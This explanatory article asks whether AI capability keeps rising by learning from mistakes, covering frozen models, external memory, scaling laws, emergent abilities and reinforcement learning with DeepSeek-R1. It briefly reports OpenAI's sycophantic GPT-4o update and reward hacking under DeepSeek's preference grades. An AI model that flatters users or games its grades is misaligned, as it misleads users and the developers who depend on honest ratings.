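# Do AI capabilities keep rising steadily as systems learn from their mistakes? Evidence on the pace of improvement

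## What the claim says and what "learning from mistakes" means

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks in response to ordinary written requests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, leading systems now pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine and write working software from simple prompts. They could do neither reliably when ChatGPT launched three years earlier. A popular explanation for this rapid improvement is that the systems learn from their mistakes, and many people conclude that they will keep improving at a steady or rising pace.

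The companies that sell these systems describe them in similar terms. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a help page for ChatGPT users, says one of the attractions of AI models is that "they can improve over time", and adds that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. This is accurate, but it describes OpenAI training a later version, and a reader could easily think the program gets better while people talk to it. "Learning" can mean training before release, adaptation during use, or using AI to build its successors, and the evidence for each is different.

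### How a model learns in training

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to turn an input into a response. Training adjusts the weights, and its first and broadest stage is called pretraining. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates the process with an unfinished sentence: "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Early in training, the model's predictions are close to random. The training software compares each prediction with the word that came next in the original text, then shifts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months.

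In pretraining, a "mistake" is a poor prediction of the text, whether or not the text is true. If the original sentence ended in "back", training corrects a model that favoured "right", even though "right" was a sensible answer. Training on a web page with an outdated tax deadline makes the model more likely to predict the outdated deadline.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later and trains the model on its own responses. As OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the developer gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and updates the weights to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The ratings can come from human preferences or from automatic checks, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. A mistake in RL is a response that got a low rating, so how well the model learns from it depends on how good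 the ratings are.

### Why a released model normally stays the same

Developers usually stop changing a model's weights before releasing it to the public. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A frozen model is a released model whose weights no longer change while people use it. To update it, the company trains and tests a new version, then replaces the old one, and the name may stay the same. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its May 2024 launch in ChatGPT, and a regular user could well have thought the changes came from the model learning from use.

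Developers freeze models partly because test results apply to a particular set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a preprint on updating models after release, lists the checks that a released model accumulates, including benchmark reports, reviews by people who try to provoke harmful behaviour, integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off. According to the preprint, the main drawback of learning after release is that these checks lose their validity, which is a bigger problem than the cost of computing. Business customers also want what worked yesterday to work today, as Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, says in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*.

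*Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, warns that hostile users could easily steer a model that updated on every piece of feedback. New training can also erase earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

There are exceptions in research. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model edited some of its own 27 billion weights. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. However, every session began from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The newspaper found no independent replication.

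### Where one correction can go

Suppose a user asks an assistant when her tax return is due, and it answers 15 April. She points out that the tax authority has moved the date to 15 May this year. The assistant apologises and uses 15 May for the rest of the conversation, so it looks to her as if the assistant has learned the new date.

At this point the correction exists only in the context, the text that the model can see while it answers. With each new message, the software feeds the whole conversation back into the model. The software developer Simon Willison compares this to a function that keeps nothing between calls. The same weights receive a longer input and return a different output. If the user opens a new chat, the context no longer contains the correction, and the model may well answer 15 April again. The correction also doesn't help other users who ask the same question.

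Many products now add an external memory, which stores notes outside the model and puts them back into its context later. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* gives the example of a moved deadline, which the user mentions once and which is then in context when the next conversation starts. The University of Sydney (2025) describes such memory as a separate database whose contents the software inserts into the prompt, out of the user's sight. The correction now carries over from chat to chat, but only for her account. She can read, edit or delete the note. Deleting the original chat does not remove it, so the note still adds 15 May to every conversation about tax the following year, when that date may be wrong.

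If the user also presses the thumbs-down button, her correction is stored as feedback, but the assistant behaves as before. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company keeps the entire rated conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's identity before using it, and may train models on it. OpenAI may train on a rated conversation even if the user has otherwise opted out of training, though by default it does not train on data from business customers. A thumbs-down is also a poor record of the mistake, since it does not mark the faulty sentence or confirm the new date.

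The correction can enter a model's weights only when a later model is trained. If the company includes the conversation in its training data, the effect can reach every user of the new model and becomes hard to undo. Anthropic will not use a deleted chat to train future models, but the chat remains part of training runs in progress and of models already trained. It is doubtful that one conversation would change much, because it is a tiny part of the training data, and the filing season may be over before the new model appears. A general habit of checking the current year's date would be more useful than the date itself, but producing that habit would take many such examples, scored consistently.

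Systems can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and validating their doubts and anger. The company had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. In the tax case, a user who wrongly insists on 15 June may likewise reward the assistant for agreeing with her.

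### Four statements inside the claim

The popular claim runs together four statements, each of which could be true or false on its own:

- **A.** Frontier capability rises at a steady pace. (A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date.)
- **B.** Learning from errors in training drives the rise.
- **C.** A released system improves through its own use.
- **D.** AI speeds up the making of its successors.

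Statement A is not about causes. Frontier capability could rise steadily because companies spend more on chips each year. It could also stall even if every training run corrected billions of errors.

Statement B is almost true by definition if "errors" includes every wrong guess in pretraining, because pretraining works by correcting those guesses. The substantial question is how much ability each additional round of correction adds, and how much of the progress comes from elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes earlier gains largely to bigger models, more data and more computing power in initial training, and gains since January 2025 increasingly to techniques applied after pretraining, including RL, and to extra computation at the time of use. Extra computation at the time of use involves no new learning, because the model works longer on each problem but its weights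 stay the same.

Whether statement C is true depends largely on what counts as the system, because it can be true of a model with an external memory but false of the model alone. Tablan (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested agents, which are models that take many steps with tools to complete a task. Their success rate stayed flat over repeated trials without memory, but rose when they had an external memory that turned past episodes into written rules, although the models' weights never changed.

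People disagree about whether that is enough. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts the optimistic view that a large enough context could hold six months of work experience and make changes to the weights unnecessary. He thinks a store of context that grows with every user cannot scale, and that lasting skill requires compressing experience into the weights. He estimates that an AI company uses 30 to 50% of its computing power to run models for users, and thinks most of what those models encounter is wasted because it doesn't help them improve.

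A weak form of statement D already describes ordinary practice. OpenAI uses its models to generate some of the material on which it trains others. Developers also use distillation, in which a smaller "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This spreads existing ability cheaply, but it cannot directly advance the frontier because it needs a stronger model to begin with. For D to hold, AI's help must make the next frontier model arrive sooner, or be better, than it would have been otherwise; merely taking part in the work is not enough. The strongest version is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors, which then do the same.

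### What "steady" can mean

What "steady" means depends on how capabilities are measured. Some researchers combine many tests into one index, such as the research group Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and "steady" then means a gain of the same number of points each year. Others measure the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes, and "steady" usually means that the time horizon doubles at regular intervals. On a single test, "steady" would mean that the percentage of correct answers rises by the same amount each year.

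An invented example shows how these claims differ. Five models are released, one a year. With each release, the index rises by ten points and the time horizon doubles. The last column gives the share of correct results on a test of tasks that each take a skilled person one hour, assuming the odds of success quadruple each time the time horizon doubles.

| Year | Index | Time horizon | Correct on one-hour tasks |
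|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 15 minutes | 6% |
| 2 | 110 | 30 minutes | 20% |
| 3 | 120 | 60 minutes | 50% |
| 4 | 130 | 120 minutes | 80% |
| 5 | 140 | 240 minutes | 94% |

Progress on the index is perfectly steady. Measured in minutes, it accelerates, with yearly gains of 15, 30, 60 and 120. Measured in per cent correct, it speeds up and then slows down, with gains of 14, 30, 30 and 14 points. In the final year, the share of failures fell from 20% to 6%, the largest proportional cut in the series, though someone who saw only the last column might conclude that progress was running out. A percentage cannot go above 100, so a constant rise on a fixed test must end, whatever happens to the underlying ability.

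The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence published before December 2025, cites an estimate that the complexity of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles about every seven months. If complexity here means task length, a limit of one hour would grow to about 3.3 hours after a year and nearly 11 hours after two, at a constant doubling time. People who agree on these figures may still disagree about whether to call the growth steady or explosive. The pace rises in the stronger sense only if the doubling time shrinks.

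Another difficulty is that equal gains in index points may not matter equally in practice. A rise from 130 to 140 could matter less than a rise from 100 to 110, or far more.

### Which evidence can test which statement

A chart of frontier scores connects different models, each normally frozen, so the line can climb for years without any released model having improved through use. Testing statement C requires comparing the same model on the same tasks with and without its accumulated experience. Statement D is harder to examine from outside because much of the relevant work happens within companies that publish little about the systems they use internally.

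| Kind of evidence | Statement it can test | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training experiments, which vary the amount of training and measure the result | B | They show what more training buys, but not how quickly companies will add it |
| Scores of released models over time | A | Many things change between two releases, so the cause of a gain stays unclear |
| Tests of learning during use | C, through context or external memory | A gain on one set of tasks may not carry over to others |
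| Attempts to update models after release | C, through changed weights | New skill may come at the price of old abilities |
| Investigations inside AI companies | D | Companies often measure their own work, and outsiders can seldom check it |
| Forecasts | A and D, once the forecast date has passed | Until then they record what people expect |

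## Training experiments: how capability changes with scale

Scaling studies help test statement B, that learning from errors in training drives the rise in capability. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, measure how well each predicts text, and fit a curve to the results. If the curve is reliable, they can use small training runs to predict the outcome of a large one.

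Researchers usually measure a model's prediction error, which they call the loss. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss for one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 10% gives 2.30. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text, and a lower average means better predictions.

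### The first scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 weights to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss fell smoothly as they increased the number of weights, the amount of text or the computing power ("compute"), as long as the other two did not limit the model. The network's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, made little difference.

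The curves were power laws, meaning that multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Each doubling of the number of weights multiplied the loss by 0.95. At that rate, halving the loss takes about 13 doublings, or a model roughly 9,000 times larger. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the trend at the largest sizes they trained, but noted that it had to flatten before the loss reached zero.

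Their results also suggested that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Over the next two years, developers mostly built larger models. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and a later model, Gopher, had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

### The Chinchilla law and its correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different recommendation. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and analysed the results in three ways. They looked for the lowest loss that any run reached at each level of compute. They also fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each, which showed a clear best size for every budget. Finally, they fitted a formula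 to all the results:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the added loss from having a limited number of weights, and the third is the added loss from limited training data. These two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, respectively.

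All three analyses suggested that weights and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion, so ten times the compute would allow about 3.2 times as much of each. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the earlier study planning every training run for the same length, which made training on less text look less effective than it could have been.

The fitted constants contained an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, had no access to the original data, so they reconstructed data for 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading model sizes from the positions of the dots and losses from their colours. The published formula fitted these points badly. Rounding the constants caused much of the problem, and the original team later confirmed that the fitting program had also stopped before it found the best values. The original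 confidence intervals were so narrow that justifying them would have required about 600,000 training runs.

| Constant | Meaning | Original fit (2022) | Corrected fit (2024), with standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Loss that no model can remove | 1.69 | 1.82 (0.03) |
| A | Size of the penalty for few weights | 406.4 | 482.0 (124.6) |
| α | How fast that penalty shrinks | 0.34 | 0.35 (0.02) |
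| B | Size of the penalty for little training | 410.7 | 2085.4 (1293.2) |
| β | How fast that penalty shrinks | 0.28 | 0.37 (0.02) |

The corrected formula also matches the other two analyses, which pointed to about 20 tokens per weight as the best use of a large budget. The original formula implied about 70.

### What a tenfold increase buys

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens, then raises both numbers tenfold, and then tenfold again. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so each increase multiplies the compute by about 100. The table shows the results of both formulas, calculated with unrounded constants.

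| Weights | Tokens | Relative compute | Loss, original fit | Loss, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1 | 2.531 | 2.530 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 100 | 2.106 | 2.131 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 10,000 | 1.897 | 1.955 |

With the corrected formula, the first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.40, and the next lowers it by only 0.18. The model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct next token rises from 8% to 12% and then to 14%. It can never pass 16%, because the loss can't fall below E.

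However, the part of the loss that can still be removed, which is the part above E, falls by about 56% each time, from 0.71 to 0.31 and then to 0.14. Both "diminishing returns" and "steady progress" are fair descriptions of these results.

The last row lies outside the range of the experiments, which stopped at about 16 billion weights. The two formulas give almost the same result for the smallest model, but for the largest, the original fit puts the remaining improvement at 0.20 and the corrected fit puts it at 0.14. *Skaling* (2026), which compares the Chinchilla formula with a revised version on the same training runs, also suggests caution about distant predictions. The two had similar errors on the most distant predictions when fitted to the full set of runs, but the Chinchilla formula's error was about six times as large when they were fitted to a restricted set.

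Extra correction lowers the loss less if the model does not also grow. If the developer raises only the training text for the 10-billion-weight model, from 200 billion to 2 trillion tokens, the corrected formula predicts that the loss will fall from 2.13 to 2.04. Under the formula, the loss stays above 1.98 however long training continues. This matters for the popular claim because it means a model of fixed size cannot keep improving at the same rate just by making and correcting more guesses of the same kind.

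Hoffmann and colleagues tested their recommendation by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took about as much compute as training Gopher, which was four times as large but was trained on less than a quarter as much text. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla also used a different training algorithm and a slightly different mix of text, but most of the gap in scores probably comes from the better balance between model size and data.

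The corrected formula gives a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. That 0.03 difference corresponded to a gap of more than seven points on the exam. Loss is therefore a poor guide to how much a change matters in practice, even when it is easy to predict.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Ability can rise unevenly even when loss falls smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger models suddenly did much better. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

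Arithmetic was one of their main examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and two-digit multiplication until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, then improved sharply. LaMDA, another family of models, needed about five times as much compute for a similar jump. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance. The developers of GPT-3 suspected its design was the cause. But greater scale later raised the score above chance in PaLM, a model of similar design with 540 billion weights. A flat score across several model sizes is therefore weak evidence that a larger model will also fail.

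In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the scoring creates many of these jumps, because many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. If a problem takes ten steps and a model has the same chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, its chance of a correct final answer is the chance for one step raised to the tenth power.

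| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

Raising accuracy per step from 50% to 60% adds half a percentage point to the final score, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 24 points. The score therefore stays near zero and then climbs steeply, even though the model gets better at the steps throughout. Small tests exaggerate this effect. On a test of 100 such problems, a model with 60% accuracy per step would score zero slightly more than half the time, and a researcher might conclude that it lacked the ability.

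Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes are not independent in practice, so they tested the argument on real models. They rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic answers by counting how many tokens would have to change to make each one correct, and by this measure the answers improved steadily with model size. When they used all-or-nothing scoring with many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also deliberately made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported this, by choosing a strict scoring rule.

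They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests and the source of many of the reported jumps. More than 92% of the emergent abilities an earlier researcher had identified there appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. This is strong evidence that scoring matters, but it does not show that all of those jumps would disappear under another rule.

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell in small models even while the scores stayed near chance. They thought the explanation was incomplete because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the model makes only one choice and can't earn partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring also hides progress, because a model may give the right option steadily more probability but score nothing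 until that option overtakes the others. When they rescored several of LaMDA's multiple-choice results with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer, the jumps disappeared.

Changing the measure does not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on the multiple-choice exams MMLU and C-Eval during training. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all began to improve only after the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also found sharp changes inside models during a single training run, but it is unclear which changes in behaviour they explain.

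Pooling easy and hard questions can also mislead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how the combined score can show a threshold that is absent when researchers look at each group separately. It recommends trusting a claimed jump more if it persists when the scoring, questions and prompt wording change, and if researchers can find a mechanism inside the model that explains it.

All-or-nothing scoring probably explains a large share of the early examples of sudden jumps, though a smaller number seem to be real. The strict score can still be the one that matters to users, because a tax calculation with nine correct steps out of ten usually gives the wrong amount. A model's usefulness can therefore change quickly even if the underlying skill improves slowly, and someone who tracks only final answers will get little warning.

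### Predicting task scores from scale

More recent studies examine how well researchers can predict a model's score on a particular task before training it. Many methods first predict the loss, or the probability of the correct answer, from the size of the training run, and then convert that prediction into a test score.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores followed a smooth, predictable line on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped, fluctuated widely or showed no trend.

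Small changes in the experiment could alter the result. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which differed in the number of answer choices and other settings. On one reading test, measuring the loss on computer code instead of ordinary web pages reversed which of two training datasets appeared better.

Some of this irregularity comes from the experiments, not the models. One study found no trend on a test of yes-or-no questions because its models were too similar in loss, but another study found the trend using models with a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues also relied on data from only two projects, and they expect that better methods could make predictions more reliable.

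Other studies report better predictions under more restricted conditions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts test scores directly from training compute. The logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law as long as the number of tokens per weight was fixed. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) adds context length to the formula. It predicted the scores of versions of Llama-2, an openly available model, across a thousandfold range of training compute.

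*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces a single formula with a separate neural network, trained to predict a model's scores from its earlier results and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on model families that were not in its training data.

These results are compatible. Scores are often predictable when researchers keep the training method fixed and check each task separately. Companies seldom keep the method fixed from one frontier model to the next, so a scaling law that works well within one series of experiments may be of little use for predicting the next product's scores.

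### Why the newest model is no longer always the largest

The early scaling laws encouraged developers to train ever larger models, and for several years frontier developers mostly did. OpenAI used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-number generation of GPT than for the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, pretraining GPT-5 would have required about 10^27 operations if the pattern had continued.

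Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI has not published exact figures. Developers had typically used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, the later stages that include RL. Around September 2024, new techniques made extra post-training much more valuable. In an illustration with round numbers, Epoch AI suggests that $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match performance that had previously required $200 million of pretraining and the same amount of post-training.

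OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, tested methods and training material to do so, and was under pressure from competitors whose models were better at writing software. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6.

Developers also have a commercial reason to depart from the Chinchilla recommendation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per weight gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that this calculation leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects many users may prefer to train a smaller model on far more text, because each answer will then be cheaper to generate.

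The growth rate of training compute depends on which models one counts. Epoch AI estimates that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, but the largest models were not always the best. Most of the best-performing models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Researchers describe better methods as gains in algorithmic efficiency, meaning that a model needs less compute to reach the same performance. If a new method halves the compute required, efficiency doubles.

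The size of a gain depends heavily on the method and on how performance is measured. The Chinchilla gain is modest. According to the corrected formula, a model with about 46 billion weights trained on about 910 billion tokens would match Gopher's loss, or prediction error, with half the compute. The new post-training techniques had a larger effect, cutting the pretraining compute needed to reach a given test score by roughly a factor of ten. Epoch AI regards this as a rough estimate from limited data and notes that it varies by test. The two gains don't form a single trend because the first is based on prediction error and the second on test scores.

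Finding better methods also takes compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments rather than final training runs or serving users. OpenAI's estimated spending on compute for research and training grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's.

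### From compute to calendar time

Scaling laws describe how much models improve with each increase in compute, but not how quickly they improve over time. That also depends on how fast companies increase their spending and improve their methods.

In the earlier example, a hundredfold increase in compute lowered the loss from 2.13 to 1.96. The table shows how long that increase would take at the two growth rates for training compute, combined with three invented rates of improvement in efficiency.

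| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute grows fivefold a year | Compute grows threefold in two and a half years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 years | 10.5 years |
| Twofold | 2.0 years | 4.1 years |
| Tenfold | 1.2 years | 1.7 years |

All six results, which range from about 14 months to more than ten years, are consistent with the same scaling law. Efficiency gains have the largest effect when compute grows slowly, so uncertainty about efficiency matters most for developers who are not expanding their training runs much.

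Even the fast scenarios assume that developers can find enough suitable text. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with 10 trillion weights would need about 216 trillion tokens to make the best use of its compute, over 150 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on. Their experiments used each piece of text less than once on average, so they do not show what happens when a developer runs short of text and has to repeat it. Epoch AI names a shortage of high-quality data as one reason training compute might grow more slowly than it expects.

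## Training experiments: how models learn from graded attempts

Reinforcement learning (RL) depends less on human-written text than pretraining does, because the model trains on its own graded attempts. This is how AI systems most literally learn from their mistakes. For maths and programming, developers mostly use problems whose answers software can check, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

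### One update, step by step

The Chinese company DeepSeek describes a widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each update has four steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times. The answers differ because it picks each token partly at random.
2. Software grades every answer. For a maths problem it compares the final answer with the known solution, and for a programming problem it runs the code on prepared tests.
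3. The software calculates each answer's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how much the scores vary).
4. Training shifts the weights so that the tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more probable, and those in answers with a negative advantage become less probable.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58.

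The developer chooses how far each update moves the weights, and the steps are usually small. If the model knows only two methods for this problem, one right and one wrong, and picks the right one 25% of the time, a small update might raise that to 25.8%. If every later group of attempts matched the model's success rate at the time, about 46 updates of that size would take it to 75%.

The size of the push depends on how many of the eight attempts succeed:

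| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success has a strong effect on the model's training, and so does a rare failure. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need a supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time, and they need harder ones as the model improves.

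The grade is also a crude correction because it covers only the final result and doesn't identify the mistake. Training therefore makes every token in a wrong answer less probable, including the good steps before the error. The model still improves because, over many attempts, good steps appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones.

### DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's o1 showed that large-scale reinforcement learning could greatly improve a model's reasoning, but OpenAI did not publish its training methods. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) credits DeepSeek with the first comprehensive public account of such methods.

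DeepSeek applied RL directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on worked solutions. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million graded attempts. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved its average score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, from 15.6% (about 5 problems) to 77.9% (about 23). Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. Both results were above the average for human competitors.

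During training, the model's answers grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, although DeepSeek had not shown it examples of this. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length of an answer after 8,200 steps, and the score jumped at that point. Some of the improvement therefore came from allowing longer answers.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer and was poor at writing and general questions, weaknesses that its training did not penalise. DeepSeek fixed much of this in a second model, DeepSeek-R1, by adding example answers and further rounds of RL. For requests without a checkable answer, DeepSeek trained a separate model to predict which responses people would prefer, and used those predictions as grades.

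DeepSeek used these preference grades only for the last 400 steps of the final RL stage. Longer training led to reward hacking, in which a model gets high grades without doing what the developer wanted. By contrast, training on checkable problems had run for more than 10,000 steps. The quality of the grading thus limits how long a model can usefully learn from its mistakes.

### Tasks that allow cheap repeated attempts

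Patel argues that a task must have a checkable result and also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point. Programming fits this well because a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a program with a missing feature, then test what each builds.

Patel's main example of a task that is easy to check but hard to repeat is computer use, in which an agent operates websites and apps as a person would. Developers can easily check that an order went through, but they can't have a thousand agents practise the same checkout on Amazon's live site, because Amazon would detect and block them. They can build copies of popular sites and apps, though Patel says this takes a lot of labour. He thinks this helps explain why computer use had improved more slowly than programming when he was writing. He also mentions a shortage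 of visual training data and how much context video takes up.

How GRPO works supports his argument. If a task allows only one attempt, the group's average is that attempt's own score, so its advantage is zero. Other RL methods avoid this by training a second network to predict the expected score, but it is still hard to tell from one result which of many decisions mattered. The number of attempts is also a problem. If each of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts had taken an hour on a live system that only one agent could use at a time, training would have lasted about 600 years.

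Scores on computer-use tests can provide evidence on only part of this. Patel expects rapid progress once models can write accurate copies of websites themselves, so a sharp rise in 2026 scores would support his view if developers had trained on such copies and count against it if they had not. Every model also has to start a benchmark from the same state, so benchmarks tend to test computer use where repeated practice is possible. A high score would not show that an agent could learn from a live system that it cannot reset.

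Patel's argument matters more for work that nobody can replay, such as building a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign. The result comes only once and may take months or years. AI companies are betting that practice on enough repeatable tasks will produce general skills that carry over to this kind of work, which Patel considers an open question. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has remarked that models may do worse with contexts longer than those they trained on. Patel sees this as a hint that skills transfer only to a limited extent, though he admits he may be reading too much into it.

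### Whether RL adds new abilities

The rise in DeepSeek's scores could mean that RL taught the model new mathematics, or that it made the model more reliable at mathematics it could already do. Researchers try to distinguish these two explanations with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 1% chance per attempt becomes a 10% chance over 10 attempts, 63% over 100 and 92% over 256.

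A hypothetical test with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters. Before RL, a model solves the first problem on 10% of attempts and the second on 2%. After RL, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts allowed | Average pass@k before RL | Average pass@k after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is the better choice for anyone who needs a right answer on the first try, but it can solve only half as many problems as it could before training.

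A similar pattern appeared when Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on maths, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with a single attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models, which researchers call base models, caught up and then overtook them. One experiment followed a model with 7 billion weights through training on 2,000 competition maths problems:

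| Training steps | Practised problems, 1 attempt | Unseen problems, 1 attempt | Unseen problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps raised the model's score on unseen problems by about 15 points, with one attempt per problem, and the next 300 raised it by only 3. Those later steps raised its score on the practised problems by another 16 points. The model was still learning from its mistakes, but what it learned was more specific to the problems it was practising.

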